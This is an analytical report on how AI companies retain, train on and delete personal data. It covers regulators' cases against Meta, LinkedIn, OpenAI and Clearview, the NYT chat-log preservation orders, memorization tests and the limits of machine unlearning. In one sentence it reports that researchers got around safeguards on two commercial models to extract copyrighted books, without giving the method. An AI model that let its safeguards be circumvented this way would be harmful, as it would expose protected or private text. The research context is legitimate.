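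His point about diaries is stronger, though the problem he describes probably affects fewer people than he implies. A diary service can base its deletion date on the user's last visit, so someone who keeps using the account as an adult need not lose anything. The ban would hurt a woman who stopped writing at 12 and returned at 30 to look for her old entries. The FTC could have protected her by letting companies keep what users deliberately saved for themselves, while barring them from using it for anything else. That exception would do little for a company that wanted to train AI on the diaries.

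Ferguson had said that the commission under President Trump should fix these problems, but it published the ban unchanged. It has since acted on another of his complaints, that COPPA hindered age checks. In February 2026 the FTC said it would let many services collect children's data for age checks without parental consent. They may use the data only for that purpose and must delete it once they no longer need it, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement* (2026). The FTC also announced a review of the rule to address age checks.

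The law firm Davis Polk expected vigorous enforcement of the amended rule. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that the FTC was "willing and eager" to enforce it. But the three recent cases the firm describes, against the game developer Cognosphere, the toy maker Apitor and Disney, all concerned companies that had collected children's data, or let others collect it, without properly notifying parents or obtaining their consent. They give little indication of how the FTC would treat a company that had obtained consent and then kept the data for five years to train AI.

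### Illuminate Education

The FTC imposed a stricter limit on Illuminate Education, a company that manages student records for schools. In December 2021 a hacker got into its cloud storage using a former employee's login details. The hacker went unnoticed for 13 days and copied backups, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education order serves as a data deletion reminder*. The backups contained the personal data of 10.1 million students, including grades and information about disabilities.

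The FTC alleged that a contractor had warned Illuminate about numerous security weaknesses almost two years before the breach, that the company had not adequately addressed them, and that it had told schools about the breach later than promised. It also faulted Illuminate's retention practices. The hacker could copy any record that the company no longer needed but had left in its backups.

The FTC proposed a settlement with Illuminate Education in December 2025. Mondaq's *FTC's proposed consent order with Illuminate Education* called the draft "a compliance refresher" because it imposed no financial penalty and mostly required security measures that any mature organization should already have. EPIC asked the FTC to strengthen the limits on data, and the FTC adopted many of its suggestions in the final order of 5 June 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*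 (2026).

Under the final order, Illuminate must delete personal information it does not reasonably need to provide the products or services its customers have requested, and must not collect or keep such information in future. It must also follow a public retention schedule that states why it collects each kind of information and when it will delete it. The FTC based its charges on weak security and misleading promises. The deletion duty is not limited to data about children under 13, so the FTC can impose a retention limit on older people's data too, although here it did so only after a breach.

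The order's test is close to one EPIC had proposed for COPPA and the FTC had rejected. A company covered by COPPA can name product improvement as a purpose and keep data for it, but Illuminate has to connect the data it keeps to a service a school has requested. Illuminate could perhaps argue that correcting faults in its current software is part of providing that service, but it would struggle to justify keeping former students' records to train a product no school has requested.

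## Regulators' cases outside the United States

Several of the main disputes outside the United States about using stored personal data for AI involve the years of posts that social media companies hold, which people wrote long before chatbots were trained on them. The largest dispute involves Facebook and Instagram.

### Meta's plan for European posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on what adults across the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC is the lead regulator for Meta and many other large technology companies because their main European establishment is in Ireland. Users learned of the plan in June, when Meta emailed them about a new privacy policy due to take effect on the 26th. Meta let users object but did not ask for their consent.

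On 6 June the campaign group noyb announced complaints to regulators in 11 countries. It argued that Meta's policy covered private as well as public data and gave people no effective right to be forgotten. Meta replied that it would use only public content. On 14 June it said it was delaying the training at the DPC's request, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

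The Data Protection Commission (DPC) then requested Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), and Meta revised its plan after the EDPB issued it. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the improvements, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, de-identification of the training data and filters on the model's output. The DPC also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. None of the listed changes limits the age of posts used for training.

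### The Cologne ruling

In May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta started the training four days later.

According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges applied the three-step test for legitimate interest and found Meta's interest "real and present" because it had described the AI assistant it wanted to build and was about to begin.

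On necessity, the judges accepted Meta's argument that training instead on anonymized data, or only on the data that a product generates as people use it, would produce an "inferior product". This is a lenient standard because a developer can nearly always argue that its model would be worse with less data. The same reasoning could justify training on almost any archive.

The judges then weighed Meta's interest against the users'. They thought the training would do little additional harm, because anyone could already see the posts. They found that users could reasonably expect training on anything posted after 26 June 2024, but the judges could not establish this for older posts. Facebook's records go back to 2004, so the judges found this expectation for less than one of about twenty years of posts.

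The court allowed Meta to use the older posts, even though users had not expected this use, because they could object or make their posts private. It also gave Meta's interest great weight, citing the EU AI Act's aim of making Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. The right to object helps users who see the notice, but someone who abandoned her account in 2013 and left her posts public may never see it.

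In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz counters that arguments about what people expected years ago can easily go too far. He argues that if Meta's unconditional opt-out were not enough, nobody could train AI models in the EU. But a regulator could restrict the use of old posts without stopping training altogether, as LinkedIn's case later showed.

The ruling is hardest on people who appear in other people's posts. Suppose a friend of the baker wrote publicly on Facebook in 2019 that the baker had kidney disease. The baker has no account, so she cannot make the post private. According to *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025), Meta has no process that would let her object to its use. The judges accepted that some people could not object, but considered the intrusion slight.

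The post also contains health data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought the GDPR's ban on using such data applies to someone in her position only once she asks for her data to be removed from the post or the training set. To do so, the baker would first have to find out that the post exists. The judges were not entirely sure of this interpretation and indicated that they would refer the question to the EU's highest court if the case went to a full trial.

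Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, criticizes the court for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page DPC statement released the night before the hearing. She adds that the judgment never mentions Llama, the general-purpose model Meta planned to train. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the consumer association's side, told her that the judges had suggested a delay of two or three months and had said the plan clearly broke a separate EU law against combining data from different platforms. The next day, the judges ruled for Meta on both laws.

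Judges may change their minds after a hearing, as Pesch acknowledges, and urgent proceedings give them little time. The ruling is final only for those proceedings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling*. Even so, it promptly led Hamburg's data protection regulator to drop his plan, announced at the hearing, to start urgent proceedings of his own. In August 2025 a second German court, in Schleswig, dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because the foundation had waited too long.

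The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the Cologne reasoning an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on customer data. It is hard to predict how far other courts will follow it. BDK Advokati presents the ruling as pragmatic but concedes that the law leaves considerable room for both strict and permissive readings. The campaign group EDRi made a similar complaint about Opinion 28/2024 in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), comparing the opinion to an inkblot in which "everyone seems to see what they want to see".

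By June 2026 the DPC had not approved Meta's AI training or found it compliant, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The DPC had not stopped the training either. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported that European and British users could still object in October 2026. An objection covers only future training, and Meta may still use what others post about the person who objected.

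### Brazil's two-month ban

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted more forcefully against Meta, ordering it on 2 July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' data. The ANPD cited an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable damage" to their rights, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* (2024). It found that Meta had no legitimate interest in the training, particularly because the data included sensitive information. It also found that Meta had not respected the principles of purpose and necessity, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024).

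The ANPD first upheld the ban, then lifted it on 30 August after approving a compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*, Meta agreed to notify users, describe the training more precisely and tell them about their right to object. These measures address a complaint about transparency better than one about purpose. They gave someone who wrote a post in 2012 a better chance of hearing about the training, but the training was still just as far from the post's original purpose.

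Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro thought the ban would discourage companies from disclosing that they train on users' data. He told Fortune (2024) that Meta "was severely punished" for being the only large technology company to announce clearly and in advance that it would train on its platforms' data. Other companies' conduct partly supports his concern. According to Pesch, users of X, formerly Twitter, learned mainly from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. LinkedIn reportedly began training on users' data before it had updated its privacy policy.

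### X and LinkedIn

In 2024 the DPC started court proceedings over Grok, which led X to suspend the model's processing of Europeans' personal data, according to GRC Report's *Irish DPC Report Shows Continued AI Scrutiny*. In the second quarter of 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of publicly accessible European posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency, and Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* lists it as ongoing. (An inquiry that the DPC opened in February 2026 concerns sexualized images apparently made with Grok, not its training data.)

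The X inquiry could matter more for old data than anything the DPC agreed with Meta. To rule on purpose limitation, the DPC will probably have to decide whether training a model is compatible with the purposes for which a platform originally collected people's posts. The EDPB left that question largely open in Opinion 28/2024.

LinkedIn approached the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025, eight months before it planned to start training its own models on European members' data. The DPC raised concerns about transparency, data minimization, sensitive data and members under 18. In response, LinkedIn cut the types of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from, according to the *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025). It also added filters to exclude potentially sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions.

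The DPC did not say how many years of data LinkedIn left out of training, or that LinkedIn had to delete that data. It also did not approve the revised plan, though it saw no need for further intervention "at present". The case still shows that a regulator can get a company to leave out some of its older data without stopping it from training a model.

### The fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating OpenAI in March 2023. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, it fined the company 15 million euros and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

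ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists OpenAI's alleged breaches: training its models without a legal ground, giving people inadequate information, having no system for checking users' ages, failing to report a data breach and not running a campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. The list does not include a breach of the GDPR's storage limit.

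A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court upheld the first without considering the others. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, the court decided the case almost entirely on a procedural point about the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which gives the regulator in one member state the lead on a company that operates in several. The judgment therefore does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal ground for training on personal data.

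The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Forum described the Garante's decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

### The fines on Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database. Its customers can upload a stranger's picture and search for matches. In May 2021 Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to five European regulators. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, all five found Clearview's practices unlawful, and each fined the company, ordered it to delete and stop using the data, or both.

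These orders went further than anything regulators required of Meta or LinkedIn, but Clearview has not obeyed all of them. Italy fined it 20 million euros in 2022. In 2025 the fine was still unpaid and Italians' data was still on Clearview's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. France imposed a further penalty because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Dutch regulator imposed the largest fine, 30.5 million euros, as Feiner reported for *The Verge*.

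Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal ruled for Clearview in 2023. On appeal, the ICO's lawyer argued that the tribunal had wrongly given a private company the immunity that foreign states have from British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal agreed with the ICO on three of its four grounds in October 2025, but in December it gave Clearview permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

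Even if the ICO wins, it may not collect the fine. URM Consulting's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* points out that fines against companies with no assets in Britain are practically unenforceable. Meta and LinkedIn, by contrast, have European establishments and want to keep serving European users, which probably explains why the DPC could get them to make changes without fining them.

### How well organizations delete data

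In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities jointly examined how organizations handle requests to erase personal data. They contacted 7,943 organizations and received 764 responses, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Public bodies sent 431 of the responses, so the results are weak evidence about AI companies in particular. The results may also be too favourable, because many organizations could choose whether to answer and some may have feared an investigation if they did.

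Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Most of the organizations had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years. If people rarely ask, organizations will delete most data only when they follow their own retention schedules, and the authorities found problems there too. Some organizations, especially small ones, struggled to work out how long they should keep data. One applied its longest retention period to everything.

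Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many organizations excluded backups from erasure by default without explaining why, while others waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Some organizations confused erasing a person's data with closing the person's account, and kept the data in their internal systems.

Many organizations anonymized data instead of deleting it, sometimes to keep it for analysis or statistics. Several authorities found that the anonymization was inadequate. In some cases the organization had only pseudonymized the data or masked part of it, so the records were still personal data. A company that wanted to keep old records for training could make the same mistake, or have a motive to overlook it.

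The EDPB's recommendations are not binding. Nine of the authorities conducted formal investigations, some of which were still under way when the EDPB adopted its findings in February 2026.

### Retention compared with other issues

The table compares the six company cases by the issue in dispute and by what happened to the old data.

| Case | Main issues | Latest reported status | Effect on old data |
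|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, EU | Legal ground, transparency, sensitive data | Training since May 2025; no approval or ban from the DPC by June 2026 | Meta leaves out posts if users object or make them private |
| Meta, Brazil | Legal ground, purpose, necessity | ANPD lifted its ban in August 2024 | Unavailable for training for about two months |
| LinkedIn | Transparency, minimization, sensitive data, minors | DPC monitoring, without approval | LinkedIn left some older data out of training |
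| X | Lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency | Inquiry open in mid-2026 | X suspended Grok's use of European data in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Italy | Legal ground, transparency, age checks, breach reporting | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 | None |
| Clearview AI | Lawfulness of its face database; jurisdiction in Britain | Italian fine unpaid in 2025; British appeal pending in March 2026 | Regulators ordered deletion, but Clearview still held Italians' data in 2025 |

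Five of the six cases concerned whether the company could lawfully use the data, and at least five involved what it had told people. Retention was not the main issue in any of them. LinkedIn's is the only case in which a company is known to have excluded data from training because of its age, but the regulator did not announce any duty to delete that data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does challenge retention periods in other fields. A draft of Ireland's revised Consumer Protection Code would have let financial firms keep for six years the details of people who asked for an insurance quote or started a mortgage application but never became customers. The DPC objected, and the final code cut the period to 12 months, according to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

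Storage limitation works well for an abandoned insurance quote, because the firm soon has no use for the details. It helps much less with social media. Somebody who posted her wedding photographs on Facebook in 2012 probably wants them to stay there, so Meta has a good reason to store them that is unrelated to AI. As long as that reason lasts, a regulator who wants to keep the photographs out of a training set has to challenge their use for training, which the Cologne judges allowed because users could object.

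## What a deletion request reaches

By the time someone deletes a chat, the company may hold it in several places. The baker's message about dialysis is first stored in the live database behind her chat history. A year later, OpenAI may also have it in backups and logs, may have saved facts from it separately, and may have trained a model on it. Her deletion request removes the database copy fairly reliably, but it doesn't change a model already trained on the message.

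### From the database to the training set

| Where a copy may be | What usually happens when the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Live database | It disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days |
| Saved memories | They may remain until the user deletes them separately |
| Backups | The copy often stays until a newer backup overwrites it |
| Logs | Entries expire on their own schedule, which is 30 days for developers who use OpenAI's programming interface |
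| Transcripts | They can outlast the recording, as Alexa's did |
| Copies for human review | Google keeps them for up to three years regardless |
| Training sets | Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training, but not out of runs already under way |
| Model weights | Nothing changes |

It is easy to overlook saved memories, the facts about a user that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to the next. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT, reports that ChatGPT extracts these facts from incoming messages without the user's active consent. One entry recorded that the user lived in a region without public transit and had had their electricity disconnected. If ChatGPT had saved the fact that the baker has dialysis, it could keep that record even after she deleted the conversation.

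Backups also complicate deletion. A company copies a whole system so that it can restore it after a failure, and removing one chat from such a copy is difficult. Suppose the company erases the chat from its live database on 31 March and overwrites each backup after 90 days. The last backup containing the chat will exist until about the end of June. If the company restores its system from that backup in May, the chat will reappear unless somebody deletes it again.

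Companies disconnect some review and training copies of a user's data from her account to protect her privacy if a copy leaks. They may then be unable to tell which copies are hers, and so unable to delete them when she asks.

### The chats OpenAI had to keep

A lawsuit can stop deletion at the first step by creating a legal hold, a duty to preserve records because they may be evidence.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in users' conversations. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted.

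The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered developers using the programming interface, unless they had a zero data retention agreement. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt.

OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*, 2025).

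The duty ended on 26 September 2025, but that October OpenAI said it would go on storing some chats from April to September because the *Times* was still demanding them. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain, and it didn't say when it would stop storing the rest. If an American user wrote about her dialysis in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next day, OpenAI may have kept it for many months instead of 30 days.

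The publishers also wanted to read a sample of chats. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It offered to search them for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Wang instead ordered it to produce 20 million de-identified chats, which OpenAI had drawn at random from those dated December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's argument that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

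The sample was at most about 0.2% of the logs. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats. Deleting a 2023 chat therefore removed the small risk that the publishers' lawyers would read it.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of de-identified logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They should therefore give a better idea of what the models produced without the filter.

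In a motion for sanctions that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of destroying evidence by deleting billions of conversations, or compressing them so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete conversations even after Wang's order. They also alleged that OpenAI had concealed its ability to search its training data and logs. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to instruct the jury that the logs showed, or would have shown, substantial copying. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

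OpenAI relied on the sample anyway. In an October brief, it said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates (summarized in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on their claims (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

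Chatbot companies that erase chats on schedule keep their promises to users, but someone who sues them may call the erasure destruction of evidence. A cautious company that expects to be sued may therefore keep more chats. Customers with zero data retention agreements avoided this problem in the dispute.

### What a model memorizes

OpenAI's figure of 24 is the number of copied passages that users happened to receive. Researchers have to try to extract training text from a model to learn what it could reproduce.

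*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorized training data if its weights store the data in some form. Extraction means that the model reproduces the data. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract, so a failed attempt to extract text does not prove that it is gone from the weights.

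*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, which starts with 100 tokens of text known to be in the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, enough to make coincidence very unlikely. Cooper warns against counting much shorter matches, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from almost anywhere. A chatbot repeating a sentence from the user's prompt isn't evidence of memorization either.

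Ahmed and colleagues used a longer version of this procedure to extract text of famous books from four commercial models. They had to get around the safeguards on two of the models, and most of the attempts recovered little of the book. Famous books are also a poor guide to the baker's message, because they are copied and quoted all over the web, while her message probably appears only once.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how much repetition matters. They took four small models, each with roughly one or two billion weights, and trained them further on 75,000 ordinary examples. Among these they planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the words that had come before an address or number and checked whether its answer included the missing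 item. They repeated the training three times for each model.

The models differed widely. Llama 3.2 reproduced 16% of the items that appeared five times in training, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 3 reproduced almost none of the items that appeared ten times or fewer, 8% of those that appeared twenty times and 62% of those that appeared fifty times.

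In a further test on Gemma 2, Noor and colleagues used the same 50 items at every level of repetition. They recovered 36% of the items after each had appeared five times in training, and 98% after fifty. With the same prompts, they recovered none after one appearance, so the prompts cannot have given the answers away.

On this evidence, a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail the baker mentioned in only one chat. Her phone number may be more likely to reappear if she asked for help with fifty letters to suppliers in separate chats and put the number in each letter. Removing duplicate passages from the training data might not eliminate the number, because the letters would differ. Deleting one of the fifty chats before training would make little difference.

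Commercial models are much larger than the ones in this experiment, and larger models tend to memorize more. A developer would also struggle to predict whose details a model might output. Noor and colleagues tried three statistical signs of memorization, and the best was only a moderate guide to which items they could extract. It scored 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

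Differentially private training limits how much any single example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma 2's accuracy fell from 87% to 74% and Llama's from 79% to 47%. A developer also has to choose this method before training, so it cannot help someone whose chat is already in a model.

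### Retraining without the data

The surest way to remove a chat from a model is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) made this the standard for removal. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. The standard therefore requires that, after a deletion, the developer is exactly as likely to end up with any given model as if it had never had the data.

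Full retraining is expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into separate parts, called shards, and training a small model on each. The system combines the models' outputs by vote. Each record affects only one model, so the developer can delete a record by retraining only that model.

Suppose that training on a million chats costs $10 million. If the company divides them into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each, each model costs $500,000. When the baker deletes her chat, the company retrains one model for $500,000 instead of all 20 for $10 million. It can save more by adding each shard's data in ten stages and storing a copy of the model before each stage. If her chat entered at the eighth stage and every stage costs the same, the company repeats only the last three, for $150,000.

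The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Ignoring the stages, 20 requests spread at random would hit about 13 of the 20 shards, and retraining those would cost $6.4 million. Sixty requests would hit about 19 shards and cost $9.5 million, nearly as much as retraining the whole model. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saved time only with fewer than three requests per shard. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would pass that point quickly.

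The tests split the training data into 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices. On a simple set of shopping records, the method handled eight deletions 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss considerably. A language model built this way would face a similar problem, because each of its 20 parts would learn from only a twentieth of the text. The company would also have to run all 20 parts to answer each question.

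In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) made the training of a single model repeatable. The system recorded the order of the examples, the random choices and the settings at each step, and saved copies of the model along the way. To delete records, it went back to a copy saved before the model had trained on any of them and repeated the rest of the training with those records blanked out. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a model trained separately without the deleted data.

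This works only if the developer starts recording before training, and deleting records scattered through the run again takes a lot of computation. A single randomly placed record comes, on average, halfway through training, so the developer has to repeat half the run. With nine such records, the first comes on average a tenth of the way through, so the developer repeats 90% of the run. With 99 records, the average rises to 99%.

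With both methods, the company needs everyone else's chats to retrain without the baker's, so a promise to delete one person's data exactly gives it a reason to keep the rest of the training set for as long as it uses the model.

### Adjusting a finished model

Most methods for making language models forget text take less computation than retraining without it, but they only approximate the result. One common method trains the model to give the text a lower probability, often while training it normally on other text to limit the damage to its other abilities.

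*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such forgetting lasts. In one experiment, the researchers had a six-billion-weight model forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method reduced its accuracy on that material from 79% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. They then trained the model on the same material again, and its accuracy returned to about 77%. They concluded that the method had mostly suppressed the information.

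That is a severe test, since anyone who can retrain a model on the baker's deleted chat already has the chat. But Xu and colleagues also found that training on other text could restore the deleted material, though more slowly. Developers often train a finished model further to improve it, so they could restore deleted material by accident.

Xu and colleagues tested repeated deletion requests by making a model forget up to 100 sets of data, one after another. The stronger settings damaged its performance on everything else, sometimes permanently. They identified only one case in which the model seemed to forget the data permanently and keep its other abilities intact.

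Deleted material can also return when a company compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Compression stores each weight less precisely, like rounding a price to the nearest dollar. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tried seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights. Models that had passed the usual tests recovered forgotten content when the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits, but not in 8. None of the seven methods could remove content thoroughly, keep the model useful and withstand compression all at once.

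*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why this happens. In a model of that size, even a strong unlearning step changes each weight by around a millionth, while the gaps between the values available in 4 bits are about 840 times as large. Rounding to 4 bits therefore usually gives each weight the value it would have had without the unlearning. The paper cites an earlier study in which compression recovered up to 83% of what a model was supposed to have forgotten.

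Some newer unlearning methods lose less of their effect when a model is compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a test in which verbatim recall of deleted book passages stayed at about 1 on a 100-point scale after 4-bit compression. For news articles, verbatim recall rose from about 1 to 6, and knowledge of their contents rose from 19 to 29. The method prevented most verbatim copying, but the model still retained a good deal of what the articles said.

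A company could describe any of these techniques as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data, and to call the others suppression or editing. If a company told the baker that its model had "unlearned" her chat, she would probably assume that the chat was gone, but the model might only have become less likely to repeat it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly warns policymakers not to confuse removing data with controlling what a model produces.

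Output filters check each answer before the user sees it and block text that matches a protected passage, but they don't change the model. They are quick to install and can stop exact copying, but *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that information may remain recoverable even when a model cannot repeat it exactly. A filter that blocked the baker's original sentence could still let through "the owner of the bakery has kidney treatment three times a week". For the filter to recognize her sentence, the company would also have to keep a copy of it, or at least a digital fingerprint.

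### Orders to destroy a model

If a company cannot remove unlawfully used data from a model, a regulator can order it to destroy the model. The FTC did this in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photographs of users who deactivated their accounts but had kept them indefinitely, and that it had used some users' photographs to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the deactivated users' photographs, the face data it had made without users' express consent, and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

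In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children. The FTC alleged that they had collected children's data without properly informing parents and getting their consent. The companies had to delete that data and destroy any models or algorithms they had built with it.

A model deletion order takes away the product a company made with unlawfully kept data, whereas a fine takes some of the profit. The loss can be large even if the company unlawfully kept only a little data. Suppose a company spends $10 million training a model on a million chats, including 10,000 that it should have deleted. Destroying the model would lose it $1,000 for each of those 10,000 chats. Even a 0.1% chance of such an order is an expected loss of $1 per chat, far more than the 13 cents the company expected to gain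 by keeping the baker's chat.

The threat of ordering a model's deletion works only if companies believe a regulator would carry it out. Everalbum's and Kurbo's products had narrow uses, and few outsiders depended on their models. Destroying a general-purpose model would disrupt the work of millions of people and the businesses that had built products on it, even if nearly all its training data was lawful. European regulators can order a model's erasure only if that is proportionate, which would be hard to show if only a tiny share of the data was unlawful. In the Alexa case, the FTC let Amazon keep the products it had already built.

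Destroying the original model might not be enough either. If the developer has published the weights, other people may have copies that it cannot recall. Other developers may also have trained new models on the original model's output. A regulator would also have to establish that the data went into the model. The publishers suing OpenAI have spent more than two years arguing over access to its training data and logs, although a regulator with investigative powers might get answers sooner.

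A cheaper remedy would be to make the developer retrain its model without the unlawful data. A regulator could order this more credibly if developers split their training data into shards or recorded their training runs, because retraining would then be less disruptive. But developers would also lose less, so the order would deter them less.

The law also leaves individuals unsure what they can demand. Higa, Bedikian and Costa (2025), in *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead*, point out that the GDPR gives people a right to erasure without defining what erasure means for an AI model, which lets companies argue that compliance is technically impossible. California addressed part of this in 2024 with AB 1008, which extends deletion rights to AI systems that can output personal information. Higa and colleagues doubt whether such protections reach the personal data used to train a model. A Californian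 could also find it hard to show that a model can output her phone number, since in the experiment by Noor and colleagues, whether a number could be output depended on the model and on how often the number appeared in its training data.

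## How longer retention enlarges data breaches

A hacker can steal only what a company still holds. A hacker who copies a chatbot company's database gets one month of conversations if the company deletes chats after 30 days, and sixty months if it keeps them for five years.

### How exposure grows with the retention period

Suppose a company receives r new records a day and deletes each one after T days. For the first T days it deletes nothing, so its store grows. After that it deletes as many records each day as it receives, and the store stays at r × T records. Let λ now be the chance, in any one year, of a breach that exposes the whole store. Then on average

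expected exposure = λ·r·T records a year

The table applies this to an invented company that receives one million chats a day and has a 2% chance of a breach each year. Anthropic or Google has used each of the three retention periods for chats.

| Retention period | Chats in the store | Expected exposure per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 million | 0.6 million |
| 18 months | About 550 million | About 11 million |
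| 5 years | About 1.8 billion | 36.5 million |

Keeping data for five years instead of 30 days multiplies the expected exposure by about 61. In most years the company loses nothing, but about once in fifty years it loses all the stored data.

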